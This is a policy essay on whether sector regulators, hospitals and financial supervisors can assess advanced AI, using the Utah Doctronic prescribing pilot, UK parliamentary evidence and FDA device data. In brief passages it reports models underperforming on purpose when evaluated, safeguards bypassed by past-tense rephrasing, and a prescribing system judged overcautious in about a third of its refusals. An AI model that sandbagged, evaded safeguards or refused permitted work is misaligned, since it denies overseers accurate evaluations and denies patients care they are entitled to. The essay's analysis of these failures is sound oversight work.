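# Can Sector Regulators and Local Bodies Assess the Risks of Advanced AI?

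## What must a body know to judge the risk of an AI system?

Advanced AI systems are highly capable general-purpose models and the agents and products that companies build on them. A general-purpose model is one trained program that can do many jobs, such as writing text, producing code and answering medical questions. An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by opening files, filling in forms or placing orders. Companies often build many products on one model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes healthcare, finance and education as relying on a small number of models, most of them from the United States and China.

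Most of the public bodies that must decide whether advanced AI systems are safe enough are older than the technology. Sector regulators oversee one industry or one kind of harm, such as medicines, banking or discrimination. Local bodies include cities, provinces and municipalities, as well as local services such as police forces and hospitals. They have to judge an AI system because somebody wants to use it in their area or service. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. It found that four in five of the bodies that govern AI there had mandates that predate general-purpose models.

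Governments had reasons beyond inertia for leaving AI to sector regulators. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, set out the choice in evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). If AI resembles electricity, governments would usually leave it to the sectors where its effects are sharpest. If it is closer to pharmaceuticals, it needs something more specific. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, favoured the pharmaceutical analogy, arguing that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), answered that AI covers everything from facial recognition cameras to ChatGPT, and that the government should first fund the existing regulators properly.

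Leverage matters too. Schwab and colleagues note that a country without a frontier developer cannot license or tax the companies that train the models, but it can tell its own hospitals and banks what to do. Anton Leicht, whose sceptical argument Schwab and colleagues set out to test, concludes that such countries should work on how people deploy AI and leave the rest. However, training determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. No single product reveals them all, so a regulator can't learn everything a model can do by examining a banking chatbot built on it.

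### The parts of a risk judgement

A risk is a possible harm, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. To judge the risk of an AI system, a body must know what the model can do, how it tends to behave, whether its safeguards hold, where people will use it, who is exposed to it, and how bad a failure would be in that setting.

A body can learn about a model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards only by testing it or getting the results from someone who has. Capabilities and tendencies need separate tests, because a model that can invent a convincing medical reference may do so hardly ever or one time in ten. Setting, exposure and severity are facts about the sector, and a ward pharmacist knows a good deal about them without having seen any code.

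*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a scheme from climate science, in which risk depends on the hazard, what is exposed to it, how vulnerable that is, and the response. A flood, for example, does little harm on an empty plain. Tests of AI models also need to take account of the setting. The European Commission's AI Office held workshops on how to match such tests to the risk, and a paper on the subject, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), recommends that test designers trace the whole path from the model to the harm, including who has access and which platform the model runs on.

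Stephenson gave the committee an example from an older, narrower kind of AI. A Home Office report of November 2025 found that the face-matching algorithm on the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%. Separately, police in London have used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger minority-ethnic populations. Someone testing the software in a laboratory could find the first problem but not the second, which comes from where the police put the cameras.

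### A hospital and a prescribing agent

Suppose a hospital has to decide whether to approve an agent that reads a patient's record and drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign. A software company sells the agent, which runs on a large AI developer's model. Utah has been testing something similar. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has let residents renew existing prescriptions through an AI chatbot, with a doctor approving every renewal in the first phase. The state has published much of the debate about it.

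A hospital already understands setting, exposure and severity. Officials assessed all three for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). An incomplete medical record matters less in an emergency department, where the clinician sees the patient in person. In chronic disease, a patient's kidney function may have changed since the dose was set, and neither a dispensing record nor a single chat with an AI reliably shows whether the dose is still right. The people most exposed are those whose situation has changed since their last prescription, such as a patient who is newly pregnant, or one on an antidepressant whom another doctor has since diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Severity varies by drug. The officials wanted flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, taken off the list of drugs the system could refill. For the blood thinners apixaban and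 rivaroxaban, they wanted the system to ask about signs of bleeding before every refill.

Risk also depends on how widely a system is used. Participants at a workshop held by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency pointed out that an error rate that looks low before launch can still put many patients at risk once a product is in wide use (*Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*). They also distinguished an error about an allergy from other errors in a summary.

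The model is harder for the hospital to assess. The hospital can run the agent on old cases and count the bad drafts, which is a fair test of one capability. But this won't show what else the model can do, and language models, unlike most medical devices, may have abilities well outside the validated scope. The model's tendencies are even harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as their more reliable counterparts. A hospital that chose the friendlier agent based on its test scores would miss this problem. In experiments, some models have also performed below their ability when being evaluated.

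A hospital can check some safeguards itself because they sit outside the model, such as a list of drugs the agent may never touch or a requirement for the doctor's signature. Other safeguards come from training, and they fail in ways that would not occur to a clinician. Researchers have got past them by putting a harmful request in the past tense. In Utah, an outside team deliberately attacked Doctronic's system and found potential vulnerabilities. Officials wrote on the status page for the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the guardrails substantially limited the likelihood of harm to typical users. That judgement depends on the users as much as on the model, so a hospital with an addiction clinic might reach a different one.

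Four parties could help answer the six questions about the prescribing agent. The fourth is a central expert unit, a government team that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

| | Hospital | Medicines regulator | Developer of the model | Central testing unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Quality of drafts on its own past cases | The seller's evidence for the stated purpose | Full internal test results | Its own tests, including for dangerous abilities |
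| How it tends to behave | Patterns in drafts, after launch | Incident reports from many hospitals | Training history, internal tests, usage data | Behaviour under test, which may differ from behaviour on the ward |
| Whether safeguards hold | Drug lists, hard stops, doctor's sign-off | The seller's evidence | Design and known failures | Results of deliberate attacks |
| Where people use it | Wards, workflow, time pressure | The declared purpose | What customers disclose | Very little |
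| Who is exposed | Its own patients | Patients nationally | Very little | Very little |
| How bad a failure would be | Clinical consequences, case by case | Records of past harm from drugs and devices | General estimates | Large-scale misuse, seldom a wrong dose |

The regulator knows less about the model than one might expect. The MHRA considers AI with a medical purpose very likely to count as a medical device, so it would probably regulate the prescribing agent. But device law assigns a risk class based on the product's intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer claims it is for, which works well for a product with one function. Lawrence Tallon of the MHRA told Eastern Eye that the rules developed around hip replacements, stethoscopes and plasters, whereas AI products keep changing after authorisation. The developer knows what data it used, which safety problems came up in training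 and how the model did on internal tests. It keeps much of this to itself, partly for legitimate reasons such as security, and the company that sells the agent may never see it either.

### Five things a body needs

To answer the six questions, or to get a trustworthy answer from someone else, a body needs staff, money, access to the model, legal powers and methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced among the *AI Act Documents*, similarly commits the developers who sign it to give their own risk managers people, money, access to information and computing power. It does not list legal powers, presumably because a developer already controls the model, whereas a hospital or regulator has to ask for access.

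Having one of these five does little to make up for lacking another. Ofcom has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, but Parliament chose to leave most content that is legal but harmful to adults out of the Online Safety Act, so Ofcom could not act on ordinary misinformation however many engineers it hired. The EHRC can demand the data behind a system that it suspects of discrimination, but Stephenson told the committee that it was short of capacity more than powers. Its budget had stood at £17.1 million since 2012. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

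A regulator can sometimes make up for a shortage of one resource with another. With more money, for example, it can eventually hire staff. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is gaining the power to order a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense, which makes up for a shortage of money and some of the shortage of staff. But someone at the regulator still has to read the report and know whether its tests were any good. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, an early study of the problem that drew on interviews with UK regulators, reported gaps in knowledge and skills as well as tight resources.

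Of the things a body must know, methods are the hardest to get, because sometimes nobody has them. During the first five months in Utah, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were the company's own physicians, so the state has begun an independent review. That would not fix everything, because reviewers can also be limited by what the AI gathers. Agreement rose to 97% after a second opinion on the disputed cases, but that opinion relied on the AI's information too. If the AI never learned of a kidney test at another clinic, the doctor reading its notes would not learn of it either, and the two would agree. Having more doctors make the same comparison would only measure the agreement rate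 more precisely. The American College of Physicians (ACP) said in a joint letter to the chair of the state's medical board that agreement rates do not on their own establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

### The chain of delegation

Legislatures cannot judge individual AI systems, so they delegate the task to a regulator, which often passes part of it to a local body or to the firm itself. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) makes Utah's chain of delegation unusually easy to follow. In 2024 the legislature created the state's AI office and let it waive rules for supervised trials. The office and the state's licensing division then signed an agreement with Doctronic. Doctronic's doctors check the prescription renewals, and the company sends the office a monthly report.

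The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the state's own body of medical experts, wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. State officials declined, replying that a doctor still approved every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. Those claims could all be true even though, as ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports, the five people overseeing the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor. Later changes cast doubt on the pre-launch review. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly objected to particular drugs, the office proposed within weeks to remove flecainide and tighten the rules on several others, all of which had passed that review. By the autumn the state had changed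 its practice. Nolla Health, which wanted its AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne creams, met the board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

A chain can also have a gap. The federal Food and Drug Administration is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought federal permission. At the far end of the chain, the firm supplies the evidence. Moritz von Knebel warns in a policy brief for Mila, the Quebec AI institute, that regulators who cannot check a claim themselves come to depend on the companies they oversee.

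### Two ways to be wrong

A weak assessor can pass a dangerous system or block a safe one, and simply being stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. If ten of 100 systems are dangerous and the assessor cannot tell which, rejecting 30 at random will on average pass seven dangerous systems and block 27 safe ones. Rejecting 60 will on average pass four dangerous systems and block 54 safe ones. To reduce both errors, the assessor has to know more. Doctronic faces the same tradeoff within its product. Its reviewers thought 31% of the system's clinical refusals were overly cautious, and the company says it can tune the system to approve more. Unless the system also gets better at telling which requests it should approve, some of the extra approvals will be wrong.

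Lawmakers face a version of this problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting for proof leaves people unprotected.

The harm done by blocking an AI system is hard to measure, because a product that never launched produces no incident reports. Utah's officials tried to estimate it. They cited an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines. They also concluded that requiring a full medical record or a telehealth appointment before AI could renew a prescription would most affect patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults on one estimate. They recommended encouraging patients to share a record and asking those who declined for a reason. However, the 125,000 deaths cover every reason for not taking medicines, from cost to forgetfulness. Matt Pavelle,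 Doctronic's co-founder, who has a commercial interest in the question, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. About three months into the pilot, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

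## How much AI expertise do sector regulators have?

An assessor who knows more can pass fewer dangerous systems without blocking more safe ones, so the existing regulators' knowledge of AI matters a good deal. In February 2026 Sir Desmond Swayne, a member of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked three of them how hard AI was to regulate and whether they needed more resources, technical expertise, legal powers or guidance. Ofcom answered that it could cope, while the equality regulator, the EHRC, was short of money. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was somewhere in between.

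### Three British regulators

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the speed of AI development was the biggest challenge, but one "that we are resourced to meet." He said Ofcom had concentrated on hiring technologists and had around 100 technology experts. He did not say whether these included Ofcom's 60 or so AI and machine-learning specialists.

Ofcom's sixty AI specialists are a substantial team, but they have a lot to cover. Breeze put the number of online services that Ofcom regulates under the Online Safety Act at about 150,000, or about 2,500 for each specialist, and Ofcom also regulates broadcasting and post. This ratio overstates the problem, since most small services will never need a machine-learning engineer's attention, but Ofcom still has to choose its cases. It is working with the ICO on one of them, an investigation of the social network X over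 its AI system Grok.

The EHRC's budget has been frozen at £17.1 million, which was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties in 2012. Stephenson called the freeze a 35% cut over ten years, which would make the budget worth roughly £11 million at the old prices. Meanwhile, the commission has taken on extra work, such as gender pay gap reporting. Stephenson expected a small cost-of-living increase in the coming financial year. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity before its spending review, but she said it never did so with the EHRC.

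With more money, Stephenson wanted the EHRC to look at social security and criminal justice, which have less oversight than areas such as healthcare, where it can work with strong regulators. Her example was a system that the tax authority, HMRC, used to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the family had not left for good. Some had come home across the land border from the Republic of Ireland, and others had never taken their flight. Somebody who knows how people travel in Northern Ireland and has time to ask could find that fault without access to a model's inner workings.

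William Malcolm, the ICO's executive director for regulatory risk and innovation, gave no headcount. He said the ICO "can always use more to do more", but that it works within its budget and sets priorities. Its remit covers AI systems that handle personal data anywhere in the economy, from the training of a model to a health app on a phone. Some of the questions this raises require technical as well as legal understanding. People have a right to have their data deleted, but information cannot simply be deleted from a trained model, so the ICO has to decide which filters or blocks would be good enough. Data protection law also requires organisations to collect as little data as they can, yet Malcolm pointed out that a model trained on less data can be more biased.

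Regulators can use their expertise only when the law lets them. Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether the EHRC, the ICO or Ofcom could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that it had no veto. The transcript records no answer from Ofcom. According to Breeze, Ofcom's powers over AI apply to particular uses after a company has deployed it. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, but nobody had yet tested this power.

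The Joint Committee on Human Rights generalised the point in September. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), states that UK regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release that poses unacceptable risks. The full report covers regulators' resources and technical expertise under separate headings, in a chapter on the problems with existing protections. The February evidence supports this separation, since Ofcom has specialists and the EHRC mainly lacks money.

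These three witnesses came from a larger group. Computer Weekly counts at least 13 UK regulators whose remits touch on AI, and nobody in government seems to have an overview of them all. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), three weeks after the regulators gave evidence, Dame Chi Onwurah asked Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about an analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee had requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a single exercise of that kind. His department looked for gaps one harm at a time, and had found and acted on one in online safety. He could not tell her whether regulators outside his department's remit had reviewed their own gaps.

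### What financial supervisors report about themselves

The figures for finance cover far more authorities in far more countries. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) draws on the largest survey, which covered 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. The centre, part of the University of Cambridge's business school, ran the survey with partners including the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements. The respondents included 130 central banks and other financial regulators, and the rest were banks, financial technology firms and AI vendors.

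Most of the headline figures measure how far each organisation uses AI itself. One in five regulators reported advanced use, meaning they were extending AI across the organisation or had already changed how they work because of it, compared with 40% of firms. Almost half of the regulators (48%) were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it at all. The most common supervisory use was monitoring markets for misconduct, which 31% were piloting or had in place.

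A regulator's own use of AI is a weak guide to whether it can assess other organizations' AI. A supervisor could competently assess a bank's credit model without having deployed a chatbot. Experience with AI may still help, because people learn how these systems fail by working with them. An examiner who has caught a language model inventing a regulation, for example, will know to check for that problem in a bank. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for the ratings and data company S&P Global, argue that slow adoption could limit supervisors' ability to assess the models that banks use. That seems somewhat plausible, but it is an inference that the adoption figures can't confirm.

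According to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*, only 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey collect data on how the industry is adopting AI, and 43% have no plan to start within two years. If all 130 authorities answered, those shares are about 31 and 56 authorities. Collecting this data requires no machine-learning expertise, since a supervisor can send its banks a form asking which models they use, for what, and who supplies them. Without the answers, it will struggle to work out which systems deserve a closer look, even if it hires more engineers.

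The missing data also undercuts the view, held by many supervisors, that financial institutions should bear primary responsibility for AI harms. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators held this view, compared with 18% of firms. It is a sensible approach because supervisors need less expertise if they can leave the technical work to the bank and punish failure. But Reuters quotes the report's warning that the principle becomes harder to apply when an outside vendor provides and manages a more autonomous system. The bank may then understand the system little better than its supervisor does.

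Another survey came closer to asking supervisors directly whether they can assess AI. The Cambridge SupTech Lab and a company called Digital Transformation Solutions published the *State of SupTech Report* in December 2025 ("suptech" is technology that supervisors use in their own work). Fernández and colleagues report that 54% of the 148 supervisors who took part indicated that they could not adequately assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. Fifty-six percent reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovation in general. The similar figures suggest that supervisors who struggle with AI may be struggling with new technology in general.

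### How far to trust the answers

All of this evidence is self-reported, and an authority may understate its expertise to get a bigger budget or overstate it to protect its reputation. Organisations with staff working on AI are also probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would make expertise look more common than it is. Digital Transformation Solutions, which co-published the suptech survey and contributed authors to the S&P Global article, owns a technology platform for governments and may benefit if supervisors conclude that they need more tools.

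The surveys' results also differ. In the suptech survey, 2% of authorities described sustained use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, while in the Cambridge survey 20% reported advanced use of AI. Some of that difference arises because the Cambridge figure includes older statistical methods. The figures for agents are harder to reconcile. About 28% of supervisors in the Cambridge survey, which would be some 36 authorities, reported piloting or using agentic AI. Fernández and colleagues, who interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities and one international institution, describe only a handful of supervisors testing agents on low-risk tasks. Perhaps some respondents counted a tool that summarises meetings as an agent. If authorities classify their tools differently, their ratings of their own competence may also be unreliable.

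I put more weight on the 54% than on the adoption figures, since officials gain little from admitting that they can't do part of their job. But the 54% has not been independently checked.

### What US federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines what federal bodies have written about AI instead of relying on self-report. It uses 684 federal documents about AI, dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, from an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They include laws, proposed laws, executive orders and agency guidance. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had scored each document for how thoroughly it dealt with 14 sectors of the economy and 24 kinds of AI risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 a clear description of what somebody must do.

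The team then compared these scores with a survey in which 272 experts rated, over three rounds, how vulnerable each sector was to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that mention the sector. For example, the experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to fraud, a 5 that converts to 1. Only 20% of the federal documents that deal with fraud mention finance, so the gap is 1 minus 0.2, or 0.8. The team combined the 24 gaps for each sector in a way that gives large ones extra weight, and calculated a second version that gives less credit for brief mentions.

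| Sector | Documents that mention it, out of 684 | Of those, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 (68%) |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 (69%) |
| Scientific services | 392 | 161 (41%) |
| Information | 310 | 139 (45%) |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 (39%) |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 (39%) |

The experts gave finance the highest median vulnerability rating for 17 of the 24 risks, but only 36 of the 684 documents set out detailed measures for it. When the team took detail into account, finance had the largest gap between vulnerability and coverage, followed by health care. Federal bodies have written most about national security, which the experts also rated highly vulnerable. Public administration and scientific services tie for second, although the experts considered public administration less vulnerable than other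 sectors to most risks.

The documents also contain little on the risks most particular to advanced AI. Nine mention the risks of several AI agents interacting, and one of those has detailed measures. Thirty-eight mention AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, 10 of them with detailed measures, and 123 mention AI with dangerous capabilities, 40 of them with detailed measures. A banking or health official would find very little federal text on what to do about interacting agents.

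This is only limited evidence about regulators' expertise. The archive mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being written for it, and finance and health care have many of them. Existing law still applies to a bank that discriminates with an algorithm, so the agency may see no need for a new document. Hung and colleagues make this point too, and describe the scores as a relative ranking of sectors, not a measure of how large any gap in regulation is. Some of the mismatch also comes from how the scores are calculated. Experts rate most sectors as fairly vulnerable, and no sector could appear in every document, so nearly every sector shows a shortfall. The AI model that did the scoring was chosen based on a comparison with human reviewers on only six documents.

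The count measures attention rather than expertise, because an agency can publish little despite having skilled examiners, or publish a great deal without staff who can apply it. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage might be thin because officials are cautious about the limits of their own technical expertise or don't want to duplicate existing rules, but the documents don't show which. They also note that some measures took up to 664 days to become law, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5. This is weak evidence of delay because the 664-day example is a flood forecasting bill that names AI as a possible research topic, so the wait for it didn't hold up any measure to make models safer.

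### Why the expertise is short

Lack of money is the most obvious reason regulators have little AI expertise, and the EHRC is the clearest example. Its budget has lost a third of its value while its duties have grown, which makes it hard to add a team of engineers. Stephenson noted that even a single legal case is expensive. The EHRC backed an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him, and she doubted that he could have afforded to sue alone. Competition for staff probably matters as well. Fernández and colleagues quote a World Economic Forum estimate that financial firms will invest about $97 billion in AI in 2027, and supervisors have to recruit many of the same people as these firms.

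When the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked regulators what held back their own use of AI, 48% named a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% technology and infrastructure. Training is the only one of the three that a regulator can improve with its existing staff. The UK government has announced a fund for regulators' AI capability.

Limited computing makes it harder for regulators to test AI. In the same survey, 46% of regulators used no cloud computing, and 24% used no foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. Fernández and colleagues describe many supervisors as stuck with old on-premises systems and rigid purchasing rules. They cite research from the Bank for International Settlements in which authorities that used the public cloud were about 47% more likely to have working AI tools. This is a correlation, and the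 reason may be that better-funded authorities have both. But a supervisor that can't run a large model has to ask the bank, or the bank's supplier, to run any test.

Some of the delay is deliberate. Many supervisors want to keep confidential information about banks within their own borders, which rules out the most convenient cloud services. They also have to be able to defend their decisions in court, so they avoid tools whose reasoning they can't explain. These are good reasons to be slow in adopting AI but much weaker reasons to be slow in learning about it, because a supervisor can study a model on invented data without putting any bank's secrets at risk.

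These problems are worse in poorer countries. In the suptech survey, only 1.8% of supervisors in developing economies had AI solutions in widespread use. At the launch of the Cambridge report, Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said that authorities in emerging markets often lack the data and skills to build AI into their work.

Hiring specialists does not give a regulator access to the models themselves. Breeze told the committee that Ofcom's conversations with the AI Security Institute, the UK's central testing unit, were very useful because Ofcom has no powers over the "upstream layer" where companies build the models. His 60 specialists can examine how a platform uses AI, but they depend on what others choose to tell them about what the underlying model can do. Financial supervisors also need a way to interpret what they find, even when they have access. Project Noor, run by the innovation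 arm of the Bank for International Settlements, is meant to give them tools for examining and explaining the models that banks use.

### Does a headcount measure the ability to judge?

Of the three regulators, only Ofcom gave a figure for its AI staff, which was 60. This measures staffing, but not how many of the 60 assess other people's systems rather than build tools for Ofcom or write policy, or whether they reach the right answer. A regulator with five good people, a clear method and access to the model might well do better than one with 60 people and a published summary.

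Researchers could easily design a better test by giving several authorities the same technical file for an AI product, with known faults planted in it, and counting how many faults each one finds. Testing even a handful of authorities this way would provide more information than another survey of several hundred. It would also show whether sector specialists catch faults that engineers miss. That ability is the main argument for sector regulation, and headcounts of engineers inevitably undervalue it.

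There is some evidence for that claim. In the child benefit case, anyone who checked whether the families had really gone could see the fault in the results. Ofcom's work on age checks succeeded without requiring it to understand any general-purpose model, though it did have to judge which methods work. It published guidance listing seven methods that it considered capable of being highly effective, and set a deadline in July 2025. Breeze said that many people had doubted whether pornography sites would comply, given the experience of other countries, but that services had since brought in the checks.

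The regulators' reply deserves to be taken seriously. Breeze said that Ofcom has a good grasp of what is happening in its sectors, and that any new coordinating body should pass matters within Ofcom's expertise back to it. Malcolm told the committee that data protection law has coped with earlier technologies and that the ICO has the powers to step in when something goes wrong. The ICO also told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

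Regulators are weakest at the limits of their remits, where advanced AI tends to fall. Ofcom can act on a chatbot that searches the web live or lets users share content with one another. Narayan acknowledged that other chatbots fall outside the Online Safety Act, and the government has asked Parliament for powers to close the gap. Malcolm also accepted that there were open questions about foundation models, because his office regulates the personal data in them and not the models themselves. Both regulators may be right that they are equipped for the job Parliament gave them, but nobody is responsible for assessing the models themselves.

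The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing regulation was not enough and called for a new AI law and a dedicated regulator. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry, reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline has passed without any commitments.

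## How far does a sector regulator's own knowledge go in medicine?

The case for sector regulators is strongest in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical device off the market until its maker has produced the evidence the law requires, whereas Britain's equality and data protection regulators told Parliament that they could not veto a new AI product. The FDA authorised its first AI device in 1995. By September 2026 its public list held 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). None of them uses generative AI, so most of the FDA's experience is with narrower systems than the ones regulators now find hardest to assess.

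### One device, step by step

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) includes LumineticsCore among the landmark authorisations. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software determines, without an eye doctor seeing the pictures, whether the patient should see a specialist or be tested again in a year.

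The FDA starts with intended use. Under the legal definition quoted in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has excluded that kind of function. LumineticsCore is intended only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and its original authorisation covered one model of camera. The FDA also warned clinics not to use it on pregnant patients because retinopathy can progress very quickly in pregnancy, which an engineer might not learn from studying the software.

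A device's route to market then depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. A device of moderate or low risk that resembles an existing one can take the 510(k) route, where the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to the earlier device. If nothing similar exists, the maker can use the De Novo route and show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. LumineticsCore, then called IDx-DR, had no predecessor in 2018, so it went through De Novo. Its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The FDA announced that the software had correctly identified 87.4% of patients with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without it.

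The software therefore missed about one sick patient in eight. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would otherwise happen to these patients, many of whom do not get a yearly eye examination. A medical regulator is well placed to judge that.

Later devices could then cite LumineticsCore as their predecessor, and the FDA cleared a competitor called EyeArt by that route in 2020. Besides resembling LumineticsCore, every later device of this type must meet the conditions the FDA set for the type, including clinical performance data. Most AI devices come through this 510(k) route. An earlier count in FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* put the share at 1,195 of 1,247 (96%).

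The last step deals with updates. A maker that changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety normally has to apply again, which is slow for software. Since 2022 the law has let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. The plan contains a list of the specific changes, a protocol for making and testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of LumineticsCore wanted to add a second camera. The plan would specify how many images to collect, from which clinics, and the detection rate below which the company would have to abandon the update. If the new version passed, the company could release it without asking the FDA again. Teaching the software to detect glaucoma would change its intended use, so it would generally need a new application.

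The FDA also recommends testing on patients from different sites than those that supplied the training data. By law, a competitor claiming that its product is similar to a device with a change plan must compare it with the version of that device that existed before any changes under the plan. This prevents a series of small updates from lowering the standard for other products.

### The evidence behind the list

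Independent researchers have been less impressed with the evidence for the typical device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) linked only 34 of the devices authorised by December 2025 to registered trials. Three of those trials measured patient outcomes such as death or serious illness. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three linked trials.

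These numbers probably overstate the problem. The team found trials through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so it could have missed trials that the summaries didn't mention. A diagnostic device doesn't always need an outcome trial, either. If doctors already know that treating retinopathy saves sight, then showing that the software finds retinopathy provides most of the evidence needed. Abulibdeh and colleagues also accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA sees reports that outsiders do not. But they are right that a hospital cannot check the evidence for itself.

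Accuracy studies are a fairer test, and many devices lack those too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, reported no such study for 218, and were unclear about the other 180. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a 2025 analysis, found that only 2% of the clinical studies were randomised trials and fewer than a third gave results by sex.

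Recalls offer a rough check on whether the missing evidence matters. In Ren's sample, makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study, against 2.6% of those with one. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a different method. Among 950 devices, those without validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall after adjustment for the type of company, the year and the specialty. Of the 182 recalls it counted, 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

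The link is weaker than it looks, however. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren's sample, 29 combined software with hardware, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other factors, the estimated effect of missing study information shrank to a 39% higher rate of recall, and the range of uncertainty included no effect. Recalls also catch only the faults that somebody notices, so software that misses a few extra tumours a year may never be recalled.

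The most common problem among recalled devices was usage, meaning that people did not use the product as the maker expected. Faults in how the software ran and in its output were almost as common. The usage finding favours the sector regulator, because a regulator that understands clinics can look for problems that a laboratory test of the model would miss.

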